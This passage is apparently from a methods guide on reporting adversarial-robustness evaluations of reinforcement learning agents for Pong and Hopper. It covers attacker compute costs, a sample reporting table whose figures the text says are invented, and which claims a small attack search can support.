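In the companion study, one attacker on Hopper took on average about 0.40 CPU-hours for RS, 0.46 for SA-RL and 0.72 for PA-AD. At those rates, two batches of all three families would take about 190 CPU-hours, or three hours on a 64-core machine. The full grid takes 1,382 CPU-hours.

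The report should let a reader judge the search for attacks as well as the robustness score. The figures below are invented, except for the cost for Hopper.

| Entry | Pong agent | Hopper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | 1/255 per pixel, whole stack | 0.075 per normalised reading |
| Choice of agent | Median clean return of 5 training runs | Median clean return of 5 training runs |
| Clean return | 20.6 | 3,310 |
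| Return with blank observations | −21 | 60 |
| Lowest return, untrained attacks | 17.9 (PGD, 50 steps, 10 restarts) | 2,150 (MAD) |
| Trained attackers | 120 PA-AD | 120 each of RS, SA-RL and PA-AD |
| Search space | Learning rates 0.0001 to 0.01, 3 exploration bonuses | Ranges used by Andam and colleagues |
| Lowest return during the search | 9.8 | 1,040 (RS) |
| Same attacker, 1,000 fresh episodes | 10.9 ± 0.4 | 1,095 ± 31 |
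| Lower bound | −21 (96% of decisions certified) | None |
| Compute | 480 GPU-hours | 190 CPU-hours |

The evaluator can conclude that the worst-case return is at most about 10.9 for the Pong agent and 1,095 for the Hopper agent. The Hopper figure rose from 1,040 to 1,095 on fresh episodes, a correction to expect when the search used only 50 episodes per attacker.

Andam and colleagues note that earlier studies often did not report the settings they tuned or the ranges they searched. Their software library, advrl, makes these easier to report. It saves the configuration of each attack, the random seeds and the return of every episode, so a reader can calculate the mean even if the paper gives only the interquartile mean.

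### What an evaluator with little compute can claim

A small search can still prove that an agent is fragile, as long as fresh episodes confirm the result.

RS is a sensible first choice because it needs the least compute and caused the lowest return in about half of the combinations that Andam and his co-authors tested. Sixty RS attackers on a MuJoCo agent take about 24 CPU-hours, and random noise and MAD add little to that. The evaluator can also use fewer test episodes, for instance by running all 60 attackers for 20 episodes each, the best ten for another 200 each, and the best of those for 1,000 fresh ones. That takes 4,200 episodes, compared with 60,000 if every attacker gets 1,000.

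A high return after such a search supports only a claim about the attackers tried. The evaluator could write that "the strongest of 60 RS attackers left this agent with 2,900 of its 3,300 points" and list the settings searched. This result doesn't show that the agent is robust at this budget, or that it is more robust than an agent that scored 2,500 under the same attackers.
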